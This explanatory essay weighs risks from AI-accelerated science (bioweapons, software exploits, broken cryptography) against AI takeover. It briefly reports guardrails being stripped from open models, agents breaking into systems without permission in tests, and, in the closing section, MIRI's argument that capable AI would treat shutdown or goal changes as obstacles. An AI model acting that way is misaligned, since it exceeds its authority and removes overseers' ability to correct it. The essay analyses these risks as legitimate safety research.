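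The odds that AI will automate most STEM research before superintelligence arrives look about even. If 60% of all research hours involve no physical work, AI would have to actually do five-sixths of that work before it passed half of the total. Many universities and companies would need years to change that much, so betting that automation comes first is roughly a bet that superintelligence won't arrive before the mid-2030s. It is less likely that automation would come first by several years.

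Some evidence could shift these odds fairly soon. Superintelligence would look more likely to come first if AI software kept improving faster while a company's supply of chips grew slowly, if small experiments reliably predicted what works in the largest models, or if AI companies shifted more of their computing from customers, including scientists, to AI research. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would make r much easier to estimate. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

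Automating most science before superintelligence would look more likely if AI progress slowed whenever growth in computing power slowed, or if adding more AI researchers soon stopped helping. Outside the AI companies, the best sign would be scientists handing whole analyses to AI and spending little of the time saved on checking the results. Orders for laboratory robots would be another sign, since a biologist who wants AI to run experiments in 2030 probably has to start buying equipment well before then.

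## Why could faster science be dangerous even with obedient AI?

Faster science could be dangerous even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked, because some users want to do harm and some discoveries would make that easy. States could also cause a disaster that none of them wanted, through mistakes or competition.

### Nielsen's argument

The scientist Michael Nielsen works at the Astera Institute, whose motto is "The future, faster". In a talk from April 2025, Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, explains why that future worries him (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A second talk, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), extends the argument, which has four steps:

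1. A deep understanding of nature serves good and bad ends alike.
2. Nature may contain discoveries that would make mass destruction cheap and easy.
3. AI that speeds up science would find them sooner and help less skilled people use them.
4. Aligning AI with its users doesn't make those discoveries go away.

The claim about understanding has the most historical support. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. In medicine, some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so their designers want to control how the viruses spread and avoid the immune system. People who can reduce a virus's ability to do these things can often increase it too. Nielsen calls this a heuristic and accepts that understanding could, on balance, do far more good than harm. But even many good discoveries wouldn't undo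 the damage from a single devastating one.

Nielsen calls the worst discoveries "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most of humanity. None is known, but the candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists who had been working towards parts of mirror life have publicly given it up. Immense destruction can be cheap to cause. For example, one person can start a ruinous fire at no cost. In 2014 the US lost about $55 billion to fire and spent another $273 billion on protection against it.

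Recipes for ruin may not exist, a view that *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis". One argument for it is that if some easy process could wreck the planet, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules have occurred by chance, whereas a researcher who understands them can search in the right place. Experts can also be confidently wrong. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

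These replies show that recipes for ruin are possible, but not that they are likely. Nielsen admits that he can't prove his hunch and that people he respects have the opposite one. But faster science could be dangerous without such recipes. A discovery that let a small group kill a million people would be a disaster even if it could never threaten the whole species.

AI could speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies and lower the skill needed to use them. Nielsen points out that a "very slow-moving species" found all the dangers we know about. The need for skill has also protected us. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, tried repeatedly to use chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. It killed dozens of people, far fewer than it wanted to. An expert AI assistant might have corrected its mistakes.

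However, the bottlenecks that slow useful science also slow weapons development. A cult with a perfect design would still need a laboratory, materials and people who could do the bench work. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said he knew a bomb-making method so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Nobody is known to have built a bomb that way, probably because fissile material is so hard to get. Physical barriers like this give much less protection against dangerous software.

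### Could aligned AI refuse?

The natural objection to the last step of the argument is that AI could decline to help. Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a terrorist's assistant that refuses is no use to the terrorist. (Such a system is not obedient in the strict sense, but it does what its developer intended.)

Nielsen argues that other people will build systems that don't refuse dangerous requests. Armed forces want models that can answer questions about weapons, and drug companies have good reasons to ask about viruses. When a model's weights are public, anyone can train it further, and Nielsen cites a case in which researchers weakened a model's guardrails for a few hundred dollars. He compares aligned AI to safe matches. Cities dealt with fire by changing buildings, through fire codes, new materials and alarms, rather than by making matches that couldn't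 burn them down. Nielsen calls such work "external alignment" and says it is usually slower, more expensive and less profitable than fixing the product.

Refusal helps a little more than the comparison suggests. Guardrails on the best models can keep a new ability away from most people for a while, and defenders can use that time. Guardrails also stop the many would-be attackers who lack the skill to remove them. But they protect the world only while every sufficiently capable system has them, so refusal mainly delays the danger.

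Nielsen also argues, more controversially, that much alignment work increases the danger, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up the race to build them. His colleague Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, aligning it matters most. Nielsen replied that companies will pay for plenty of alignment work anyway, so extra effort is better spent elsewhere. This dispute is about priorities, and someone who disagrees with Nielsen about them can still accept that alignment isn't enough.

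### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, a technology that would make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation had left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which describes today's world, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation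 even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table adds ways in which obedient AI could contribute to each.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What obedient AI could add |
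|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people choose it | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Expert help for people without training |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Better ways to track submarines or shoot down missiles |
| 2b | Many people each do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | A sudden boom in industry |
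| 0 | A discovery has a hidden, catastrophic effect | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Many more unfamiliar experiments |

Only the first type needs anyone with apocalyptic motives. It also involves a trade-off between how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

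The other types can trap sensible governments and companies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a nuclear power that develops effective missile defences. It could then strike first without fear of retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might attack before the defences were ready. Every AI involved could be obeying a request to protect its country. The paper's example of slow, cumulative damage is a set of fusion plants that produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth. Their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even if they emitted no greenhouse gases.

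Hidden effects have surprised very good scientists. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. An aligned AI could make the same kind of mistake in an unfamiliar field, although it should make fewer of them if it is a better scientist than humans are.

Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns about relying too much on governance. This warning is serious because Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global government, with surveillance that a tyrant could abuse.

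Nielsen suggests treating the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but couldn't threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense. He thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost. On this view there may be no single "black ball", an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it, and safety depends on whether protection keeps up with the growing capacity for destruction.

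### Does speed add risk or only move it?

The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns the level of technology rather than the speed of progress, but speed affects how much risk falls within a given period. In a simple model where each year's worth of research at the normal pace carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the risk over an ordinary decade is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If AI fits a century of research into that decade, the risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

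That is nearly ten times the near-term risk. But the same research at the normal pace would also have carried a 9.5% risk, spread over a hundred years. Speed alone moves this risk earlier without adding to it. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, people draw the same balls sooner. People alive today would still have good reason to mind, since more of the risk would fall within their lifetimes.

Faster science might even reduce the total risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes "step hazard", which comes with each advance, from "state hazard", which accumulates for as long as a dangerous technology exists. Gan writes about loss of control over AI, but the distinction applies to other technologies too. Nuclear arsenals, for example, pose a risk every year even without new discoveries. If research will eventually eliminate such a danger, faster research means fewer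 years of exposure.

The table shows the total risk over the same century of research under different assumptions.

| Where the risk comes from | Research takes 100 years | Research takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for each year's worth of research | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% for each calendar year, until the research is complete and removes the danger | 9.5% | 1% |
| As in the first row, but hazard rises with the pace of research to the power of 1.5 | 9.5% | 27% |

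In the third row, rushing makes research more dangerous, perhaps because people skip checks or have no time to learn from one discovery before making the next. Research at ten times the pace then creates about 32 times as much hazard each year, instead of ten times.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the best case that faster progress lowers total existential risk. If the world stopped at today's level of technology, it would face the present risk of nuclear war every year, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. In one of their simulations, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden leap ten years ahead raises it by roughly 0.7 percentage points. The 2025 version of the paper concludes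 that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may well be high.

This is a good objection to the idea that slower is always safer. But the basic argument assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what happens otherwise. They set the hazard equal to A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls over time as policies and protective tools improve:

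x = 1/(1 + t)².

If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls fast enough that civilisation could survive indefinitely, but if it grows like (1 + t)^1.5 while protections stay on their old schedule, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. AI seems likely to speed up science much more than legislatures, so this exception may be closer to reality than the rule.

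Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that science will let more people engineer deadly viruses. In Clancy's model, if civilisation can't end, the gains in health and income outweigh the new dangers as long as those dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year. Forecasts from a large tournament on existential risk were well below that. If extinction is possible, the result depends on whose forecasts are used, because those of the tournament's subject experts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as those of its superforecasters. With the experts' figures, faster science is harmful on balance in one version of the model for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare.

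Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and notes that faster science could shorten the dangerous period. But if the best defences will come from AI, speeding up biology without speeding up AI would give attackers their tools before defenders have theirs, so the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than their average speed.

### When dangers pile up

A second model includes defence. Suppose new dangers appear at a rate of λ per year, and people need L years to defend against each one. On average, about λL dangers are undefended at any time. With one new danger every five years (λ = 0.2) and five years to defend against it, that average is one. If research runs ten times as fast, λ rises to 2, and even if AI also helps defenders and cuts L to three years, the average rises to six.

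If each open danger has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, but the total risk falls. A century's worth of research creates 20 dangers at either pace. At the normal pace, they are open for 20 × 5 = 100 "danger-years", which gives the same 9.5% risk as before. At the fast pace, they are open for only 60, which gives about 6%. Faster defence therefore addresses the worry about total risk, but it leaves the near-term risk about six times as high as at the normal pace.

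The total risk would rise if there were too few defenders. Suppose governments can start work on only one new danger a year. That is enough at the normal pace. At the fast pace, two appear every year, so ten are waiting by the end of the decade, and governments need ten more years to start work on them all. The waiting adds 100 danger-years to the original 60 and raises the total risk to about 15%.

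Dangers might also combine. Nielsen describes discoveries that are moderately worrying alone but much worse together. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of open dangers, so six times as many dangers make about 36 times as many pairs. Even though the fast period is a tenth as long, dangers would have about 3.6 times as much opportunity to combine.

How far L can fall depends on the defence. Software companies can send out a fix over the internet, but a vaccine needs trials and factories, and a treaty needs signatures. Many new threats require a response from the whole of society, which Nielsen expects to be only as fast as society's institutions. In the simple version of the model, any reduction in L lowers the total risk. But to keep the number of open dangers from rising, L would have to shrink by the same factor that λ grew, which here means from five years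 to six months.

Some defences avoid the delay because people can build them before they know what the threat is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that spot new pathogens. Nielsen mentions a rough calculation that space in a high-security biology laboratory costs at most a few times as much as San Francisco property, which suggests that rich countries could afford much safer buildings if they had to.

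This model can also account for AI systems refusing dangerous requests. If guardrails keep a dangerous ability from the public for a year while defenders use it, the public can exploit each danger for two years instead of three, and the average number they can exploit at any one time falls from six to four.

### Wider access and slow institutions

The 0.1% chance per open danger depends on how many people could exploit it. Suppose 1,000 specialists have the necessary skill, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The annual risk is then about 0.1%. If AI gives the same skill to a million people with the same tendencies, the annual risk rises to 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%, without any new discovery.

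In practice, access wouldn't widen so smoothly. Most of the million would lack equipment and materials, and the police would catch some of the others. Wider access would also help people working on defence. But a defence often has to work everywhere, and one competent group may be enough for a successful attack.

Keeping AI in a few hands would reduce this danger but create another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even dictators now depend on supporters who could abandon them. A ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would need far fewer supporters. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire, but an obedient AI would not, which makes it more dangerous in that situation than a disobedient one.

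Institutions would also have less time for each decision. In the paper's thought experiment, the last century of events happens ten times as fast, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". In reality, people mostly wouldn't speed up along with technology. In the paper's analogy, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help leaders understand their options faster, but the leaders would still have to trust the advice and reach agreement with one another.

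### Which challenges can wait?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two questions for deciding which problems people can leave for AI to solve: will the problem arrive before AI can help with it, and will the best chance to act disappear before then? If the answer to both is no, people can probably wait.

| Challenge | Example | Can it wait for AI's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive technologies | Pathogens, or insect-sized armed drones | No, they may arrive first |
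| Concentration of power | A leader with a loyal robot army | No, it may arrive first, and winners have little reason to share power afterwards |
| Damage to public reasoning | Cheap, personalised propaganda | No, it may arrive first |
| Locked-in values | A regime whose AI supporters never waver | No, the chance to prevent it may pass |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety pull ahead | No, the chance to agree on rules may pass |
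| Digital minds | Companies create AI systems that might suffer | No, early laws may be hard to change |
| Space | One country claims most of the solar system's resources | No, countries may soon negotiate lasting rules |
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build objects atom by atom | Mostly yes, it will probably arrive late |

The paper's full list also includes AI takeover, the chance to share a huge increase in wealth, and challenges that nobody has thought of yet. Only some of the challenges on the list come from new discoveries. A leader could build a loyal army with fairly ordinary robots, and propaganda doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. But most of the challenges could arise even if every AI did what its user asked, so they count as transition risk.

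The test is about when to prepare, so we can learn little from it about how likely or serious each challenge is. It also depends on people using AI's help once it exists. Many civil servants who handle sensitive work can't use the best publicly available models, and if that continued, a government could face a new weapon without advice that its citizens already had. The paper recommends fixing the rules on procurement and security early, because even a few months' delay could matter when research is moving that fast.

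## What evidence is there that AI brings dangerous discoveries closer?

The clearest evidence comes from cryptography. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The evidence from biology is much weaker. In each field, AI could spread existing dangerous knowledge to more people, produce new dangerous knowledge, or strengthen defences.

### Biology

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices acquire risky laboratory skills ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind that doctors use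 in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. By a rough calculation, at least 13 people with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

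Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

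The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

This trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but AI has improved a great deal since then. The trial also involved only novices. AI might help trained biologists more, because they can already do the bench work and are more likely to notice bad advice. Five people finished with only the internet, which is a reason to doubt that laboratory skill is an insurmountable barrier, although they had free equipment and supplies, and eight weeks to practise.

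Experts had expected AI to matter more than the trial suggests. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters in 2025 about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

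*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that AI had already reached some of these abilities when the study came out. So by the experts' reckoning, the risk may already have risen. But they took good test scores as a sign that AI would help people in practice, and the later trial found that models with excellent scores gave novices little help. The fivefold increase may therefore be too high for the models of 2025.

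In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts expected two safeguards together to bring the risk back close to its baseline. First, companies would keep the weights of the strongest models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts expected this to work even if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. Screening looks more durable because it works whichever model the customer used, whereas private weights help only until someone releases an equally good model for anyone to download.

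AI has also designed viruses that don't exist in nature. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a model trained on genomes to design about 300 versions of a well-studied virus that infects bacteria. They reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses can't infect people and might help treat infections that resist antibiotics. The team also excluded viruses that infect animals or plants from the training data.

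This is evidence that AI can produce new biological knowledge that others could misuse. It is much weaker evidence that AI could design a virus that spreads among people. Such a virus would have to survive in the human body, evade the immune system and pass from person to person, and a designer can't test all of that in a dish of bacteria.

AI could help defenders too. The models that design proteins to bind to a chosen target might speed up the search for treatments during an outbreak, though not the clinical trials.

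### Computer security

Attackers don't need a laboratory to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that at launch, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws by itself in almost every program the company's researchers tried, including several major encryption libraries. A model that can do both produces dangerous new knowledge and removes much of the need for skill, because its user doesn't have to understand the flaw.

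This is a developer's claim about its own product, and "almost every" program doesn't indicate how serious the flaws were. But similar worries led OpenAI to restrict Astra. The flaws would matter whether a criminal directed the model or an agent broke into real systems without permission, as happened in several tests in 2026.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, but they have to find nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers fix 95. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Even after developers release a fix, many users take weeks or months to install it.

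Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage. It lets them prove mathematically that a program can't have a certain kind of flaw, instead of searching for flaws one by one. This used to be extremely slow. Proving the security of one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now do the hardest parts, so security may no longer depend on fixing each flaw before attackers use it. Galois does this kind of work for customers, so it has an interest in the argument, but AI's results in mathematics support it.

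In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of them. One proof, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, shows that single-threaded test programs built from one library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

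That guarantee is valuable because attackers often use memory errors to break into computers. But it doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or mistakes in what the software is supposed to do. It also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a criminal. Many important systems have far more than 200,000 lines of code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs below that size and using other defences for larger ones.

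AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at first, at least against organisations that are slow to update their software. Attackers can use a new flaw immediately, while defenders have to replace or verify decades of old code. Defenders may gain more in the long run, but proving that a program implements an encryption method correctly doesn't help if the method itself is weak.

### Cryptography

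Nearly all online encryption depends on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve in practice. Someone who finds a faster way to solve them may be able to read messages or forge digital signatures. The method that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis is far too slow to break any code in use.

Anthropic's first results, in July 2026, also did not harm any systems in use. Its model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing documents digitally whose designers hoped it would resist attacks by quantum computers. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. A scheme with 128 bits of security should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, so halving the bits would cut this to about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

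Doubling the size of HAWK's keys could theoretically restore its security, but would remove much of the efficiency that was its main advantage over its rivals. Anthropic's code recovered a key from HAWK-256, a deliberately weakened version, in under four hours on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

The second July result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the model made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The faster attack still needs an impractical amount of data, and nobody relies on the seven-round version.

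Green's main worry about the HAWK attack is that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model combined well-known tools that human experts could have combined. There may be many more such combinations that nobody has tried, and AI can try them easily.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can find new attacks on cryptographic methods or only remember old ones. Its 191 tasks are based on real methods, mostly from competitions run by NIST, the US standards body. For one control task, researchers had published an attack after the models' training data ended. None of the models reproduced it, which suggests that some of their success on other tasks came from memory. But on the hardest tasks, models found new attacks on two schemes, KINDI and SpoC. Two of Anthropic's models found the SpoC attack independently, so if one company keeps a discovery like this secret, another may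 still make it.

In November Anthropic released results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, depend on hard problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that one of them, ML-KEM, already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages on Signal and iMessage.

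Cryptographers had expected that even a quantum computer's running time would grow exponentially with n, the size of the structured part. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm whose running time grows as n^(O(log n)). Ignoring constants, raising n from 256 to 65,536 increases 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2^65,536, but n^(log₂ n) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶.

However, those constants make the attack useless at the sizes people use. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains security by adding more structured parts. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. Older attacks need much less work and are still out of reach. The group, made up of leading cryptographers, expects someone to improve the new algorithm soon but doesn't know whether the improvements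 will matter in practice.

In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) thinks the rumours before this release damaged trust more than the mathematics did. She stresses that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break any real system. She was right about the lattice results, but the next disclosures did concern real systems.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies and the agencies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and the companies say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

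Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the two companies found a flaw in a weaker version of this encryption method, and that attackers wouldn't need a quantum computer to exploit it. The companies haven't published the details. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer can easily multiply a point on a curve by a secret number, but recovering the secret number from the result should be practically impossible. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Google and Mozilla are dropping a widely used standard based on elliptic curves from their browsers.

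| Result in 2026 | What it affects | Threat to systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | A theoretical assumption | None |
| Attack on HAWK | A proposed signature scheme | None |
| Faster attack on AES | A version with seven of the ten rounds | None |
| Lattice algorithm | Problems behind some post-quantum standards | None so far, but someone may improve it |
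| Weaknesses announced in December | Some cryptography that protects the internet | Real, but not immediate or widespread |

The weaknesses announced in December are the best real example of transition risk so far. Researchers found them while using AI to do mathematics, and anyone else who found them could use them to harm many people. This danger doesn't depend on an AI having goals of its own.

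So far, the companies have handled their findings well. They told the government promptly and withheld the details. They also restricted access to their best models and moved the deadline for upgrading their own systems to the first half of 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). But two companies found the weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third company or a hostile government might soon find them too.

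Replacing cryptography takes much longer. An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA now wants owners of national security systems to speed up immediately. It warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and upgrading a system can't protect data they have already copied.

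Anthropic said its lattice results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which some of the new standards depend on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group still recommends switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less work. It suggests combining methods that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace any one method quickly.

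### From a test score to a catastrophe

A high score on a virology test is many steps from an epidemic. Someone has to want to cause one, get past the model's safeguards and receive correct advice. They then need the materials, the skill to use them, and a result that works outside the laboratory. The police and health authorities also have to fail to stop it.

An attacker's chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each step. The numbers below are invented, and each is the chance that the attacker completes a step after completing the earlier ones.

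| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding correct information | 50% | 90% |
| Getting materials | 10% | 10% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 5% | 7% |
| Causing a large outbreak despite the response | 10% | 10% |
| All four | 1 in 4,000 | About 1 in 1,600 |

In this example, AI makes each attempt about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Most of the increase comes from better information, but even perfect information could only have doubled the chance of success, because attackers found the information they needed half the time without AI. AI would have to help with materials or laboratory work to make a much bigger difference. It could also encourage more people to try. If three times as many did, the expected number of successes would be about 7.6 times as high.

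Sceptics argue that materials, skill and intent are still the real limits. They can cite Aum Shinrikyo's failures and the novices who gained little from AI in the 2025 trial. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, and those who do might lack the patience for months of laboratory work. This is a strong case against expecting today's AI to cause a biological catastrophe by itself. The case would be weaker if automated laboratories became widely available and did the bench work for anyone who could pay.

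The case is already much weaker for software and cryptography. An attack there needs a computer instead of a laboratory, and once one expert has turned a flaw into a working program, thousands of people can copy it. Many people also have a motive, since criminals can make money from stolen data and governments want to read each other's messages. But most digital attacks cost money or expose secrets without killing anyone. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people, but the attacker would have to keep the systems down long enough and stop engineers from switching to manual control or restoring backups.

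## Is this a larger near-term risk than a misaligned agent?

Faster science is probably a larger near-term risk than a misaligned agent for disasters that kill thousands of people or cost many billions of dollars. Takeover by misaligned AI is probably the larger near-term risk for disasters that humanity could never recover from, but this judgement is much shakier because estimates of takeover risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

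### The break-even condition

Let q be the probability that AI automates most research before superintelligence exists, and t the probability that this automation then causes a catastrophe. The transition is a larger near-term risk than a misaligned agent if q × t exceeds the probability of takeover over the same years. If q is 60% and t is 5%, the probability of takeover would have to be below 3%. The table gives the break-even probability of takeover for other values of q and t.

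| | t = 1% | t = 5% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| q = 0.6 | 0.6% | 3% | 12% |
| q = 0.9 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 18% |

Automation looks about as likely as not to come first, but q must be lower than that because it covers only the next ten years, and AI might not automate most research until after 2036. Late automation would also leave less time for a catastrophe within that period. If automated research carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, t would be about 7% with seven years left and about 2% with two.

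On the other hand, q × t leaves out part of the transition risk. AI can speed up dangerous research without automating most science, and an obedient superintelligence could invent weapons too. If u is the chance of such a catastrophe when automation doesn't come first, the full transition risk is

q × t + (1 − q) × u.

If q is 0.4, t is 5% and u is 3%, that comes to 3.8%, almost twice the 2% from q × t alone. So transition risk could exceed takeover risk even if superintelligence came first.

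Nobody has published a forecast of t or u. The nearest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, in which the median expert expected certain AI abilities to add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. The best generalist forecasters gave similar answers. If automation added 1.2 percentage points a year for three years, t would be about 3.6%, and multiplying it by a q of 0.4 would give 1.4%. But the experts were forecasting epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, which is far less severe than takeover. They also had in mind AI that advises people, not AI that does most of the research, and their figure leaves out wars and cyberattacks.

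### The case that takeover dominates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied how to align superintelligence for about two decades, and it expects AI takeover to far outweigh every other danger. MIRI's *The Problem* begins with the point that AI progress doesn't stop at human level. In about a year, Go AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one.

MIRI argues that an AI able to finish long, difficult tasks has to keep pursuing its goal when it meets obstacles. The chess program Stockfish does this when an opponent blocks one plan and it switches to another. For an AI that acts in the world, people who try to switch it off or change its goal are also obstacles, almost whatever the goal is.

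The last part of the argument is that developers can't reliably choose the goal. They train a neural network until it behaves well, which doesn't tell them why it behaves well. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things that used to help with that, such as sweet and fatty food, and then invented junk food. Developers usually fix such problems by trial and error. MIRI thinks they would have to succeed the first time with a superintelligence, because many of the problems don't show up in weaker systems. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively.

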